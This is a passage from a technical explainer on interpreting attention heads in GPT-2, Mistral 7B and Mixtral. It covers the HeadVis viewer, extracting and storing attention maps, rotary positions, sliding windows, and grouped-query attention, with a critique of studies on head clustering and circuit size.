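That doubt seems justified for the middle layers, where it isn't clear which set of vectors to compare with. In the first layers, the input vectors are the natural choice because the residual stream is still close to them. To find out what a head copies, a researcher can put input vectors through the OV circuit and compare the result with the output vectors. Gould and colleagues' test for successor heads already works this way and doesn't need shared vectors. The QK circuit is harder to project because rotary positions also insert a rotation between the query and key matrices, so a word list is valid for only one distance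 between tokens. Projection onto the vocabulary therefore needs only small changes to show what a head writes, but it works poorly for showing where the head attends.

### Searching many texts with HeadVis

One head can do several jobs, so a viewer that shows one text at a time can mislead. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's viewer, which covers a large collection of texts instead. A user starts with the head selector, a scatter plot with one dot per head. Either axis can show the layer, the induction score or another measurement, and heads at the extremes are often worth opening. HeadVis then shows passages grouped by the head's largest attention weight in each, and hovering over a token shows where it attends.

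For any pair of tokens, HeadVis can also calculate feature attributions, which divide the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the attended token. A second calculation does the same for the head's output. Luger and colleagues use these attributions in several case studies of heads whose maps are hard to interpret.

HeadVis's selector and examples should work almost unchanged on Mistral and Mixtral, because HeadVis computes its measurements from the attention weights or, in a few cases, from the scores before the softmax. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that the interpretability site Neuronpedia offers HeadVis for 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. They don't mention Mistral 7B or Mixtral. But Neuronpedia's *Llama3.3-70B-IT* page has a HeadVis panel, and that much larger Meta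 model also uses rotary positions and grouped-query attention, so Mistral's attention design shouldn't be an obstacle.

Feature attributions are much harder to transfer because they require a dictionary of features trained for that particular model. Luger and colleagues used one with 10 million features for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. A dictionary for Mistral probably wouldn't fit Mixtral, even though the two models appear to be related.

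Anthropic released only part of HeadVis as working code. Its *headvis* repository contains the finished interface, but the programs that run the model and answer live requests are outlines with exact descriptions of the data formats. Anthropic suggests having Claude fill them in, and the instructions use GPT-2 as their example. The missing functions include support for typing in a new text. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code. An online demo covers every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and some heads in Haiku 3.5.

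HeadVis skips the first row and first column when it searches for large weights, so it ignores the first word of a GPT-2 text that has no BOS token.

### Getting the weights out of the model

These models may not return attention weights when loaded with default settings. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention calculate attention in small blocks and never build the full matrix of weights, so they can't return it. Hugging Face's 2026 guide *Attention backends* lists `sdpa`, PyTorch's built-in fast version, as the default. To get the weights, a user can load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, which selects the slower basic implementation, and set `output_attentions=True`.

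According to an older guide in *Add support for sdpa*, the library gives a warning and switches to `eager` automatically when a user requests attention weights with `sdpa`. In the newer guide, the weights are an optional output of an attention function, so it is safer to select `eager` explicitly and check that the result isn't empty.

According to Hugging Face's documentation, Mixtral outputs one attention array per layer, with a full map for each of the 32 query heads. Hugging Face's library also has a mask visualiser, which is easy to confuse with an attention viewer. It shows which tokens the model is allowed to attend to, not how much it attends to them. It is useful for checking whether someone has loaded Mixtral with the wrong sliding window.

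Mixtral needs about 90 GB of graphics memory at two bytes per parameter. Rounding the parameters to four bits reduces this to about 27 GB, which fits on a single 40 GB card. Rounding slightly alters the queries and keys, so a researcher should first compare a few attention maps with those of the unrounded model.

### Storing the maps

A complete set of maps for one text takes (number of heads) × (number of tokens)² × 2 bytes, if each weight takes two bytes.

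| Model | Tokens | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | 144 × 1,024² × 2 | 0.3 GB |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 1,024 × 4,096² × 2 | 34 GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32,768 | 1,024 × 32,768² × 2 | 2.2 TB |

Leaving out the masked half of each map cuts these figures roughly in half. A 30-token sentence takes less than 2 MB in Mistral, so short texts are no problem. At Mixtral's full context length, even one layer takes 69 GB, which `eager` has to build all at once. Because the softmax is computed separately for each row, a programmer can instead calculate a few hundred rows at a time, save what is needed and discard the rest.

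Researchers usually save space by keeping only part of the data. The simplest way is to sample fewer texts, as Yeh and colleagues did with 200 sentences, but this misses rare behaviour. If a head does something distinctive in one sentence out of 10,000, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including that sentence.

Summary statistics take almost no space, but they don't record which tokens a head attends to. If one head always attends five tokens back, and another splits its attention equally between the previous token and the token nine places back, both have a mean distance of five.

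HeadVis stores either the largest weights in each row or all weights above a cut-off, along with their positions. Keeping the ten largest in each row would reduce Mixtral's 2.2 TB to about 2 GB, at six bytes per entry. This works well only for heads that concentrate on a few tokens. If a row spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, the ten largest weights cover only 1% of it. Any summary statistics are therefore best calculated before the small weights are discarded.

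Researchers can also store the queries and keys instead of the maps. In each layer, a Mixtral token has 32 queries and 8 keys of 128 numbers each. Over 32 layers, that is about 328 KB per token, or 10.7 GB for 32,768 tokens. Software can then recalculate any row when needed, with no loss apart from rounding. This looks like the best choice for long texts, although the researcher has to write the code to extract the vectors.

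### Comparing maps with different tokens

GPT-2 and Mistral split text into tokens differently, so their attention maps of the same sentence often differ in size. GPT-2 splits "The baseball player hit a home run" into seven tokens, giving a 7 by 7 map, or 8 by 8 with a BOS token in front. If, hypothetically, Mistral's tokenizer split "baseball" into "base" and "ball", its map would be 9 by 9 with its BOS token, and the two models' maps could not be compared cell by cell.

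The usual solution is to merge tokens into words. The rule is to add up the weights over the tokens of an attended word, and to average them over the tokens of an attending word. Here is an invented Mistral map for the first three words, without the BOS token:

| | The | base | ball | player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **base** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| **ball** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
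| **player** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Adding the columns for "base" and "ball" gives "player" a weight of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 on "baseball". The same addition changes the row for "base" to 0.6, 0.4, 0 and the row for "ball" to 0.2, 0.8, 0. The average of those two rows is 0.4, 0.6, 0:

| | The | baseball | player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **baseball** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **player** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

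Every row still sums to 1. Averaging the columns as well would have given "player" an attention weight of only 0.35 on "baseball" and a row total of 0.65. In a real comparison, the BOS token can keep its own row and column, as long as GPT-2's input also has a BOS token.

Merging tokens into words hides the attention between tokens of the same word. In the first table, 0.7 of the attention from "ball" goes to "base", the token before it. In the second, that weight is part of the attention from "baseball" to itself. A previous-token head could therefore look like a head that attends to the current word, especially in text with many split words. It is better to calculate scores for previous-token or induction heads on each model's own tokens, and to merge only when comparing two maps of the same text.

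## How do rotary positions and sliding windows change the maps?

GPT-2 adds position to each token's vector once, before the first layer, while Mistral and Mixtral rotate the queries and keys in every layer. Both designs can, in different ways, produce the same stripes in an attention map, but some methods of interpreting GPT-2's queries and keys give misleading results in the newer models. The sliding window in Mistral 7B leaves part of the map blank on long texts.

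### Position vectors in GPT-2

Suppose that t is a token's vector, p is its position vector and W is a head's QK circuit. Leaving out normalisation and biases, the score between tokens i and j in the first layer is

(tᵢ + pᵢ) W (tⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = tᵢWtⱼᵀ + tᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWtⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ

The first term compares the two words, the last compares their positions, and the middle two mix words with positions. A head can respond to words and positions separately because, according to *gpt2 positional encs*, GPT-2's learned position vectors are almost at right angles to its token vectors.

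This formula does not force the score to depend on distance, so GPT-2 could have learned one rule for positions 10 and 9 and another for positions 500 and 499. In practice, it learned something close to a distance rule. Its position vectors lie along a spiral, as *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes, so a step of one token is a similar movement anywhere in the text. *positional kernels of attention heads* describes first-layer heads whose positional pattern moves with the attending token. Head 0.7 attends more to nearby tokens, attention in head 0.9 declines slowly with distance, and attention in head 0.5 is close to uniform.

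### Why rotation depends only on distance

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary position embedding, which builds the distance rule into the calculation. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Mistral's head dimension of 128 gives 64 pairs. Each pair has a fixed speed θ, and the model turns the arrow of the token at position i by an angle of iθ. For one pair, the result follows in three steps:

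1. Before rotation, the query arrow has length |q| and points at angle α. The key arrow has length |k| and points at angle β.
2. After rotation, the query at position i points at α + iθ and the key at position j points at β + jθ. Their lengths stay the same.
3. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, which gives |q| |k| cos(β − α − (i − j)θ).

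The positions now appear only as the difference i − j. Moving both tokens 100 places along adds 100θ to both angles and leaves the score unchanged. The head's full score is the sum over all 64 pairs. RoPE doesn't rotate the values, so it affects where a head attends but not what it copies from there.

### Two ways to make a previous-token stripe

Previous-token heads in GPT-2 mostly rely on the causal mask for exact token order, rather than matching each position vector with the one before it. Averaging GPT-2 small's position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share one vector, barely changes the maps of heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11. Some early heads attend roughly evenly to everything before a token, and their output depends on how far along the token is. Heads 2.2 and 3.3 use this output to give later tokens higher scores, and they also lower the score of any token that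 resembles the current one. The mask removes future tokens and the lowered score rules out the current token, so the previous token scores highest. Head 4.11 combines signals from several such heads and has a much cleaner stripe, although it works less well when the same token occurs twice in a row.

With RoPE, a single head in the first layer can attend to the previous token. Before rotation, the key arrow only has to be the query arrow turned forward by θ. RoPE rotates the previous token's key by θ less than the current token's query, so the two line up exactly. At distance r, the pair's score is |q| |k| cos((r − 1)θ), which is highest at r = 1.

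Here is an invented example with the rotation speeds of the first Mistral 7B and |q| |k| = 9 for every pair:

| Distance | Score from the fastest pair | Score from the eight fastest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 4.9 | 56.6 |
| 1 (previous token) | 9.0 | 72.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 56.6 |
| 3 | −3.7 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 8.6 | −25.8 |

The fastest pair turns one radian (57°) per token and completes a full turn after about 6.3 tokens, so its angle is nearly the same at distances 1 and 7. The other pairs repeat after different distances, so together they distinguish the two. On a short text, this head would give about 0.66 of its attention to the previous token. Doubling the length of both the queries and the keys would raise that to 0.99.

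Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that this method can bring the weight as close to 1 as desired, and that a single head with no position information can't. If a text consists of a BOS token followed by two copies of another token, the copies have identical keys, so neither can receive more than half of the attention.

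They then looked for the method in Gemma 7B, an open Google model, and found a previous-token head in the first layer. For seven tokens, its scores were between 13.7 and 35.3 for the previous token and between −1.5 and 5.2 for the current token. Perfectly aligned arrows would have scored between 55 and 102, so the head matches the construction only partially. Two heads that attend to the current token match it much more closely, with scores of roughly 70% to 90% of the maximum.

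### Do slow pairs carry content?

Barbero and colleagues also measured the length of each pair's arrows in Gemma 7B, using ten quotations from Shakespeare. A pair with short arrows can add little to any attention score. In every layer, the longest arrows were in the slow pairs, and the heads that relied heavily on fast pairs attended by position. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with grouped-query attention like Mistral's, showed much the same pattern. Barbero and colleagues suspect that slow pairs carry content, because two words that match in a slow pair still match when they are further apart.

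One Gemma head combines both uses, so neither "positional" nor "semantic" fully describes it. It attends to the previous token if that is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. The fast pairs detect the apostrophe's position, while one slow pair adds about 24.9 to the score of the BOS token and subtracts about 85.5 from that of any other token.

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found unusually large query and key values concentrated in the slow pairs of Mistral 7B v0.3 and every other RoPE model they examined, but not in GPT-2. When they replaced the largest values in Llama 3 8B with an average, accuracy at finding a password hidden in the prompt fell from 100% to 9% or less, while accuracy on facts about cities fell only from 99.4% to 88.2%. They concluded that the large values matter most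 for understanding context. But their comparison replaced the smallest values, which contribute little to a dot product anyway. The experiment shows that large values matter, but doesn't establish that slow pairs are specialised for content.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, dispute this division. A slow pair still encodes distance, only more coarsely, and they argue that which pairs a model uses depends on how far apart related tokens are in its training data. To test this, they trained small models on sequences in which a hidden value stayed the same for blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens. Models trained on longer blocks relied on slower pairs. The average speed was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the π that their theory predicts.

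Other recent work suggests that models don't need all of their pairs. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues) found a band of pairs with long arrows in several models, and switching off rotation in the pairs slower than this band made little difference. The paper infers that the models hardly use those slower pairs, but a pair that barely turns would behave almost the same without rotation even if a head relied on it heavily. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy* (Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of redundancy, because weakening certain dimensions caused no measurable loss of accuracy. *AdaRoPE* (2026) also reports that heads use few of their pairs, and argues that each head should have its own speeds. In *LeRoPE* (2026), models that learned their rotation speeds outperformed those with fixed speeds at every size from 52 million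 to 2.5 billion parameters.

A proof and results from two trained models therefore give good support for the link between fast pairs and positional heads. The link between slow pairs and content is weaker and depends on how far the slow pairs turn within a text, which differs between versions of Mistral.

### Rotation speeds in each version

Rotary pair n, counted from 0, turns by base^(−2n/d) radians per token, where d is the head dimension, so it repeats every 2π × base^(2n/d) tokens. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) gives this formula for the period with a base of 10,000. The slowest of Mistral's 64 pairs is n = 63.

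| | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation base | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Middle pair (n = 32) repeats after | 628 tokens | 6,283 tokens | 6,283 tokens |
| Slowest pair repeats after | 54,000 tokens | 5.1 million tokens | 5.1 million tokens |
| Sliding window | 4,096 tokens | none | none |
| Greatest distance within one map | about 4,100 tokens | about 32,800 tokens | about 32,800 tokens |
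| Slowest pair's turn over that distance | 27° | 2.3° | 2.3° |

The base and window for v0.1 come from a fine-tuned model's Hugging Face configuration file, which lists v0.1 as the source model. *Beyond Flashcards* (2024) gives the base for v0.2 and confirms that v0.2 has no sliding window.

A perfect match in the slowest pair keeps 89% of its strength after a turn of 27°, as in v0.1, and 99.9% after a turn of 2.3°, as in Mixtral. The slowest pair can therefore carry content almost regardless of distance in Mixtral, while distance has a small effect in v0.1. If Mixtral had kept the base of 10,000, this pair would have turned by 217° over the full context, and a perfect match at that distance would have lowered the score.

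Changing the base hardly affects the fastest pairs. The fastest rotates one radian per token in all three models, and the second fastest rotates 0.87 radians in v0.1 and 0.81 in Mixtral. Previous-token heads in v0.1 and Mixtral should therefore be easy to compare. Heads that work over hundreds of tokens are more likely to differ, because the middle pairs rotate up to ten times more slowly in Mixtral. If Mixtral started from v0.1's attention weights, further training would have had to adjust those heads most.

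### Reading queries and keys after rotation

BertViz's neuron view shows the products of matching query and key numbers one by one. With RoPE, these products change with absolute position even when their total doesn't. For the fastest pair in the previous-token example, with both arrows of length 3, the two products are 2.6 and 6.4 for tokens at positions 1 and 0, and 8.8 and 0.2 for tokens at positions 3 and 2. Both totals are 9 because the distance is 1 each time, but a plot of single numbers would wrongly make the first number look much more important at the later positions.

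The smallest unit worth plotting is thus a pair. Wu and colleagues write its contribution at distance r as

a cos(θr) + b sin(θr), with a = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and b = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁

where the q and k are the numbers before rotation. The term b multiplies the first number of the query by the second number of the key, and the reverse, so a view that only multiplies matching numbers leaves it out.

It's also easy to pair the wrong numbers. Jin and colleagues' formula pairs neighbours, such as numbers 0 and 1. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) pairs each number in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half, which in Mistral would pair number 0 with number 64. The two layouts are equivalent if the weights are ordered to match, so a researcher should use the layout of the software that runs the model.

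In GPT-2, a single matrix W gives a head's word-to-word scores at any distance, whereas a Mistral head has a different matrix for every distance. In Mixtral that would be 32,768 matrices per head, but a researcher only needs to store 128. Each of the head's 64 rotary pairs has one matrix for its cosine term, a, and one for its sine term, b. Summing these matrices, weighted by the cosines and sines for a given distance, gives the matrix for that distance.

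### The sliding window

Mistral 7B v0.1 has a sliding window of 4,096 tokens, including the attending token, so the maps of shorter texts are unchanged. On a text of 8,192 tokens, the window blanks out a triangle in the lower left of every map, covering a quarter of the cells that the causal mask alone would leave open. From the 4,097th token onwards, no token can attend to the first one, so the dark first column common in attention maps ends after row 4,096.

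Information can still travel further by moving through several layers. Token 4,000 can draw on token 100 in one layer, and token 8,000 can draw on token 4,000 in a later layer. The reach of about 131,000 tokens that Jiang and colleagues calculate for all 32 layers is a theoretical upper limit, since some head has to pass the information on at every step. No single map shows the whole route, so the dark cell at token 4,000 in the later layer doesn't show that the information came from token 100.

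The window also affects how researchers collect keys. Jiang and colleagues describe a memory-saving buffer with 4,096 slots, in which token i goes into slot i mod 4,096. When a text is longer than 4,096 tokens, new tokens overwrite the oldest ones, so the slots are no longer in text order. Anyone who builds a map from this buffer has to reorder the columns first.

On 14 December 2023, the day of the Mixtral correction, TimeRobber also proposed a one-line change to v0.1's configuration, with the comment "Doesn't use sliding window attention", and closed the proposal the same day. The comment may have been meant for Mixtral, and it is too weak as evidence to outweigh Jiang and colleagues' explicit description of the window.

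### Which blank areas does the model learn?

In all these models, the causal mask blanks the upper-right triangle. In v0.1, the window also blanks the lower-left triangle on long texts. Every other pale area comes from the scores the model computes. The softmax gives each unmasked cell a weight above zero, although software may round very small weights down to zero.

A mask produces a straight edge at the same distance in every head and on every text, whereas a learned edge varies. Checking the scores before the softmax resolves unclear cases, because masked cells hold minus infinity or a very large negative number, and unmasked cells hold ordinary values.

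If a Mistral map is pale far from the diagonal but still inside the window, the head has learned to ignore distant tokens. RoPE does not force this pattern, although Su and colleagues presented declining attention with distance as one of its properties. Barbero and colleagues show that the decline appears when the queries and keys already point the same way. With random queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance, and for any query and distance there is a key that makes the score highest at exactly that distance.

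### A steady trend in Mistral's weights

Some patterns are visible in the query and key weights without running the model on any text. The singular values of a head's QK circuit measure how strongly it responds along each of its independent directions. Squaring these values, taking their standard deviation for each head and averaging over the heads gives one number per layer. In Mistral 7B Instruct, this number falls almost continuously with depth. Its squared rank correlation with depth is about 0.98, and the same trend appears in all three versions of the model. Models of similar size in the Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families show no trend as strong.

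Rotary positions and grouped keys can't fully explain the decline, because Llama 3 has both. The rotation base and the window don't seem to be responsible either, since v0.1 and v0.2 differ in both but show the same decline. Its meaning for attention is also unclear, because it could reflect smaller weights in later layers or a more even spread over the available directions.

The calculation multiplies the query and key weights without any rotation between them. In Mistral, the result applies only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself, and the singular values may change at other distances. The comparison also leaves out GPT-2 and all mixture-of-experts models. Repeating the calculation for Mixtral at several distances would show whether Mixtral shares Mistral's unusual trend, and would be fairly quick because it needs only the weights.

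## What changes when query heads share keys and values?

Each layer of Mistral has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, with four heads sharing each set. Each head still has its own attention map, so the four can attend to different places, but they match their queries against the same keys and copy from the same values. Some evidence suggests that heads in the same group do related jobs. The stronger claim, that sharing makes a model's circuits simpler, rests mainly on one comparison with serious problems.

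### One set of keys and four queries

In Mistral and Mixtral, the output of query head i is

headᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √128) V_g Oᵢ, with g = floor(i / 4)

Qᵢ holds the head's rotated queries, K_g holds the rotated keys of KV head g, V_g holds that KV head's values, and Oᵢ is the head's slice of the output matrix. "Floor" means rounding down. Query heads and KV heads are both numbered from 0, so query heads 0 to 3 use KV head 0, heads 4 to 7 use KV head 1, and heads 28 to 31 use KV head 7. *FreeKV* (2025) gives the same rule for any grouped-query model, dividing the head's number by the group size and rounding down. In GPT-2 the group size is 1, so g always equals i.

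| Matrices in one layer | GPT-2 small | Mistral 7B and Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 12 | 32 |
| Key | 12 | 8 |
| Value | 12 | 8 |
| Output (one slice per head) | 12 | 32 |

Query heads share keys and values to save memory. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Mistral's eight KV heads need about 131 KB per token at two bytes per number, and 32 would need 524 KB. At Mixtral's full context of 32,768 tokens, sharing reduces the total from 17.2 GB to 4.3 GB.

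Two invented heads from the same group can illustrate how sharing affects the attention maps. Head A is the one from the start, whose query for "sat" was (1, 2, 0, 1). Head B has the query (2, 0, 1, 0). The example leaves out rotation and uses value vectors of only two numbers.

| | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 0, 1) |
| Shared value | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
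| Weight in head A | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Weight in head B | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Head A attends mostly to "cat" and head B mostly to "The", although both compare their queries with the same three keys. Weighting the shared values by each head's attention gives (0.33, 0.91) for A and (0.90, 0.26) for B. The output matrices can make the heads' outputs differ more. If A's matrix leaves its result unchanged and B's reverses the sign, A writes (0.33, 0.91) and B writes (−0.90, −0.26).

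*BELT* (2026) expresses this as a sum with one term per query head. Every term contains the same product of the token vectors and the value matrix, but has different attention weights before it and a different output matrix after it.

Sharing keys and values limits what the four heads in a group can read together, although each head alone is no more limited than it would be with its own keys and values. If "cat" and "dog" had the same value vector, no head in the group could pass on which animal the text mentioned, whatever its query or output matrix. If they had the same key before rotation, each of the four heads would give both words the same score, apart from the effect of distance.

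Sharing value matrices greatly reduces how much of the residual stream a layer can move between tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 value matrices per layer, each reading 64 dimensions, so together they can cover all 768 dimensions of the stream. Mistral has eight per layer, each reading 128, so one layer can move information from at most 1,024 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. With a separate value matrix for every query head, the limit would be 4,096.

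Sharing may also make some kinds of head easier to learn. An induction head needs keys that contain a record of the previous token. Once a KV head in Mistral has such keys, all four of its query heads can use them, and each only has to learn a suitable query. If this happens during training, heads of the same kind should share a KV head more often than they would by chance.

### Do heads in the same group do similar jobs?

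Some published lists of heads allow a rough test. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (Tran, Li et al., 2025) lists the eight strongest retrieval heads in Mistral 7B, which attend to the passage the model is copying from a long text. In layer.head notation, they are 18.0, 12.7, 12.6, 18.2, 18.3, 18.1, 30.8 and 28.0. Heads 18.0 to 18.3 form a complete KV group, and 12.6 and 12.7 share KV head 1 of layer 12.

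The group boundaries depend on whether the head numbering starts at 0 or 1. These lists include a head 0, so grouping the heads from 0 is right. The model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has the same arrangement of heads as the first version.

Eight heads picked at random from 1,024 would include a whole KV group about 4 times in 10 million. This figure makes coincidence look too unlikely, because retrieval heads tend to gather in certain layers. Given that four of the eight are in layer 18, four heads picked at random from that layer's 32 would form a complete group 8 times in 35,960, or about once in 4,500. Chance is still a poor explanation, even allowing for our tendency to notice striking patterns after the fact.

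The other lists show much less clustering. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same numbers of layers, query heads and KV heads, the corresponding list contains one pair of heads from the same group (16.20 and 16.23). Three of the listed heads are in layer 16, and three heads chosen at random from one layer would include such a pair 28% of the time, so this pair is not evidence of clustering.

Tran and colleagues also ranked the heads of both models in two other ways, by how much attention they give to a relevant document and by how well they separate it from similar but irrelevant ones. None of the four lists contains two heads from the same group. For Mistral, the list based on separating documents includes head 18.0 but none of the other three heads in its group, and head 12.7 but not 12.6.

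All of these rankings use only attention weights, not the heads' outputs, so the direct link between the four heads in layer 18 is their shared keys. These seem to make the passage easy for all four heads to find. Their queries still differ enough that only one head reaches the top eight on a more demanding test.

The evidence is more consistent for what grouped heads write. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) describes MAPS, a method that infers a head's function from its value and output matrices without running the model. It passes each vocabulary token's input vector through the head's OV circuit and checks which tokens score highest. In Llama 3.1, a head counts as mapping countries to capitals if the right capital is among the 25 highest-scoring tokens for at least 15% of the countries tested. A second version tests for heads that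 lower the capital's score.

Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads in Llama 3.1 often implement or suppress the same relation, which they call a side effect of the grouped structure. The shared value matrix could explain this. If it extracts information about a country from "France", one head's output matrix can map this information to a higher logit for "Paris" and another's can map it to a lower one.

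Some similarity within a group is almost inevitable on this measurement, since half of each OV circuit is the same for the whole group. Judging the size of the effect would require comparing similarity within groups to similarity between heads from different groups in the same layer. MAPS also leaves out queries and keys, so two heads that both map countries to capitals may still attend to different words.

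### Related heads that are not copies

Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, measured the relationship between grouped heads in seven models, including Mistral 7B. They started with single heads. An OV circuit's output has the same dimension as its input, so the output can go through the same circuit again. In some heads, the second pass gives nearly the same vector as the first, multiplied by a constant α, which can be negative.

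Feng and Li score this property from 0 to 1 and call a head strong at 0.9 or above. In Mistral 7B v0.3, 72 of 1,024 heads reach that level. Pythia 2.8B, which has separate keys and values for every head, also has 72 strong heads out of 1,024, so the property itself doesn't come from sharing.

Sharing values extends this scaling to the other heads in the group. Suppose that head j is strong, with constant α, and that head i uses the same value matrix. That matrix maps j's output to roughly α times what it maps j's input to. So if head i received j's output instead of the original token vector, it would write roughly α times what it would have written from the original.

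Mistral's 72 strong heads each have three partners, which gives 216 pairs to test. For the median pair, the predicted vector accounts for about 93% of the actual result, and the measured constant is 0.97 times the predicted one. When Feng and Li replaced the partner with the head in the corresponding slot of the next KV group, that ratio fell to 0.014.

The heads in a group are far from identical. Across the models, Feng and Li found 157 pairs of strong heads and compared their OV circuits on a scale where 1 means identical apart from size and sign. In the five models with at least ten such pairs, the median similarity was between 0.32 and 0.49. Two heads in a group share a value matrix, so their OV circuits ignore the same parts of the residual stream, but they can write quite different things to it.

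This result is about the weights, and Feng and Li don't claim that the model uses it. Heads in one layer run in parallel, so head i never receives head j's output from that layer in normal operation. The result still gives a reason to treat grouped heads as related, but not as a single head, when counting them.

### Does sharing make circuits simpler?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that grouped-query attention concentrates a model's circuits in very few heads. If so, Mistral might be easier to interpret than a multi-head model of the same size. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. It covers three tasks:

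- choosing the right name in sentences about Mary and John, with 500 sentences per model
- continuing a repeated sequence, with 200 sequences of random tokens
- recalling facts, such as the capital of France, from a set of 493

For each task, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The factual test has two versions, one using the facts that the model being tested knows and one using only the facts that all three models in the family know.

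| Model | Query heads per KV head | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts the model knows | Facts the family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Qwen models need between one and six removals. Most of the Pythia figures for sequences and facts are far higher, but the gap on names is small, and Pythia-6.9B loses its ability to recall facts after only four removals. Pythia-160M can't continue repeated sequences even with nothing removed, so its entry in that column isn't evidence about a circuit.

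The biggest problem is that removing a head probably doesn't mean the same thing in the two families. Venkatesh notes that removing one KV head disrupts every query head that uses it, and the results suggest that this happened throughout the Qwen tests. The most important heads for factual recall were 4.7, 0.6 and 0.0 in the three models, in order of size. The models have groups of seven, six and seven query heads respectively, and each of these three heads is the first in its group. We would expect this if naming any head removed its whole group, because all the heads in the group would get the same score and software usually returns the first of several tied entries. By chance, all three would be first in their groups about once in 294 tries.

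The comparison changes when we count query heads, because one removal in Qwen silences six or seven of them. That is more than the two to five that have to be removed in Pythia for names. For repeated sequences, six removals in six different groups would silence 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 22 and 28 in the two larger Pythia models. For facts, the count is still lower in Qwen than in most of the Pythia models, at six or seven heads against 36 to 135. The exception is Pythia-6.9B, where the count is four.

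A second problem is that the most important head for both names and facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B is in layer 0. Every later layer builds on this layer's output, so removing half of its attention (one of two KV heads in the 1.5B model) could harm nearly everything the model does. In Venkatesh's controls, removing a random head from a middle layer did no damage to the choice of names, and removing other layers in the 1.5B model didn't reduce factual accuracy. These controls show that layer 0 is unusually important, but not that it holds a circuit for names or facts. To show that, one would want to check whether the model still predicts ordinary text after the same removal.

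In the two smaller Qwen models, the removal made the model prefer the wrong name. A badly damaged model might also favour "John" because that name appears twice and more recently, so the preference need not be a targeted effect. Venkatesh also treats it as a strength that the same Qwen heads matter for both easy and hard facts, but general damage would produce that result too.

Two inconsistencies make the factual results harder to use. The text reports eight removals for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the table lists one. This discrepancy affects Venkatesh's claim that recall collapses into a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The text also attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B to one KV head, while the caption of another table attributes it to removing all the attention heads in layer 0.

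Even with these points resolved, the comparison would still cover only two model families. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 was given questions to answer.

Evidence from other grouped-query models doesn't fit the claim well. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B by how much each writes towards the correct answer when the model retrieves information from a long text. Removing the top five heads lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones only from 0.401 to 0.321, although removing the top 50 brought it to zero. Elhelo and Geva found that removing the heads for a relation often did less damage in Llama 3.1 than in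 the multi-head models they tested. Neither experiment was designed to compare types of attention, but a general tendency towards one-head circuits should have shown up in both.

### What would a fair test look like?

A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether query heads share keys and values, with the same training data, tokenizer, depth, width and number of query heads. The experimenter should train each model several times, because copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random seeds already differ in the size of their circuits. The experimenter should then remove single query heads in both models and, in a separate test, remove whole groups.

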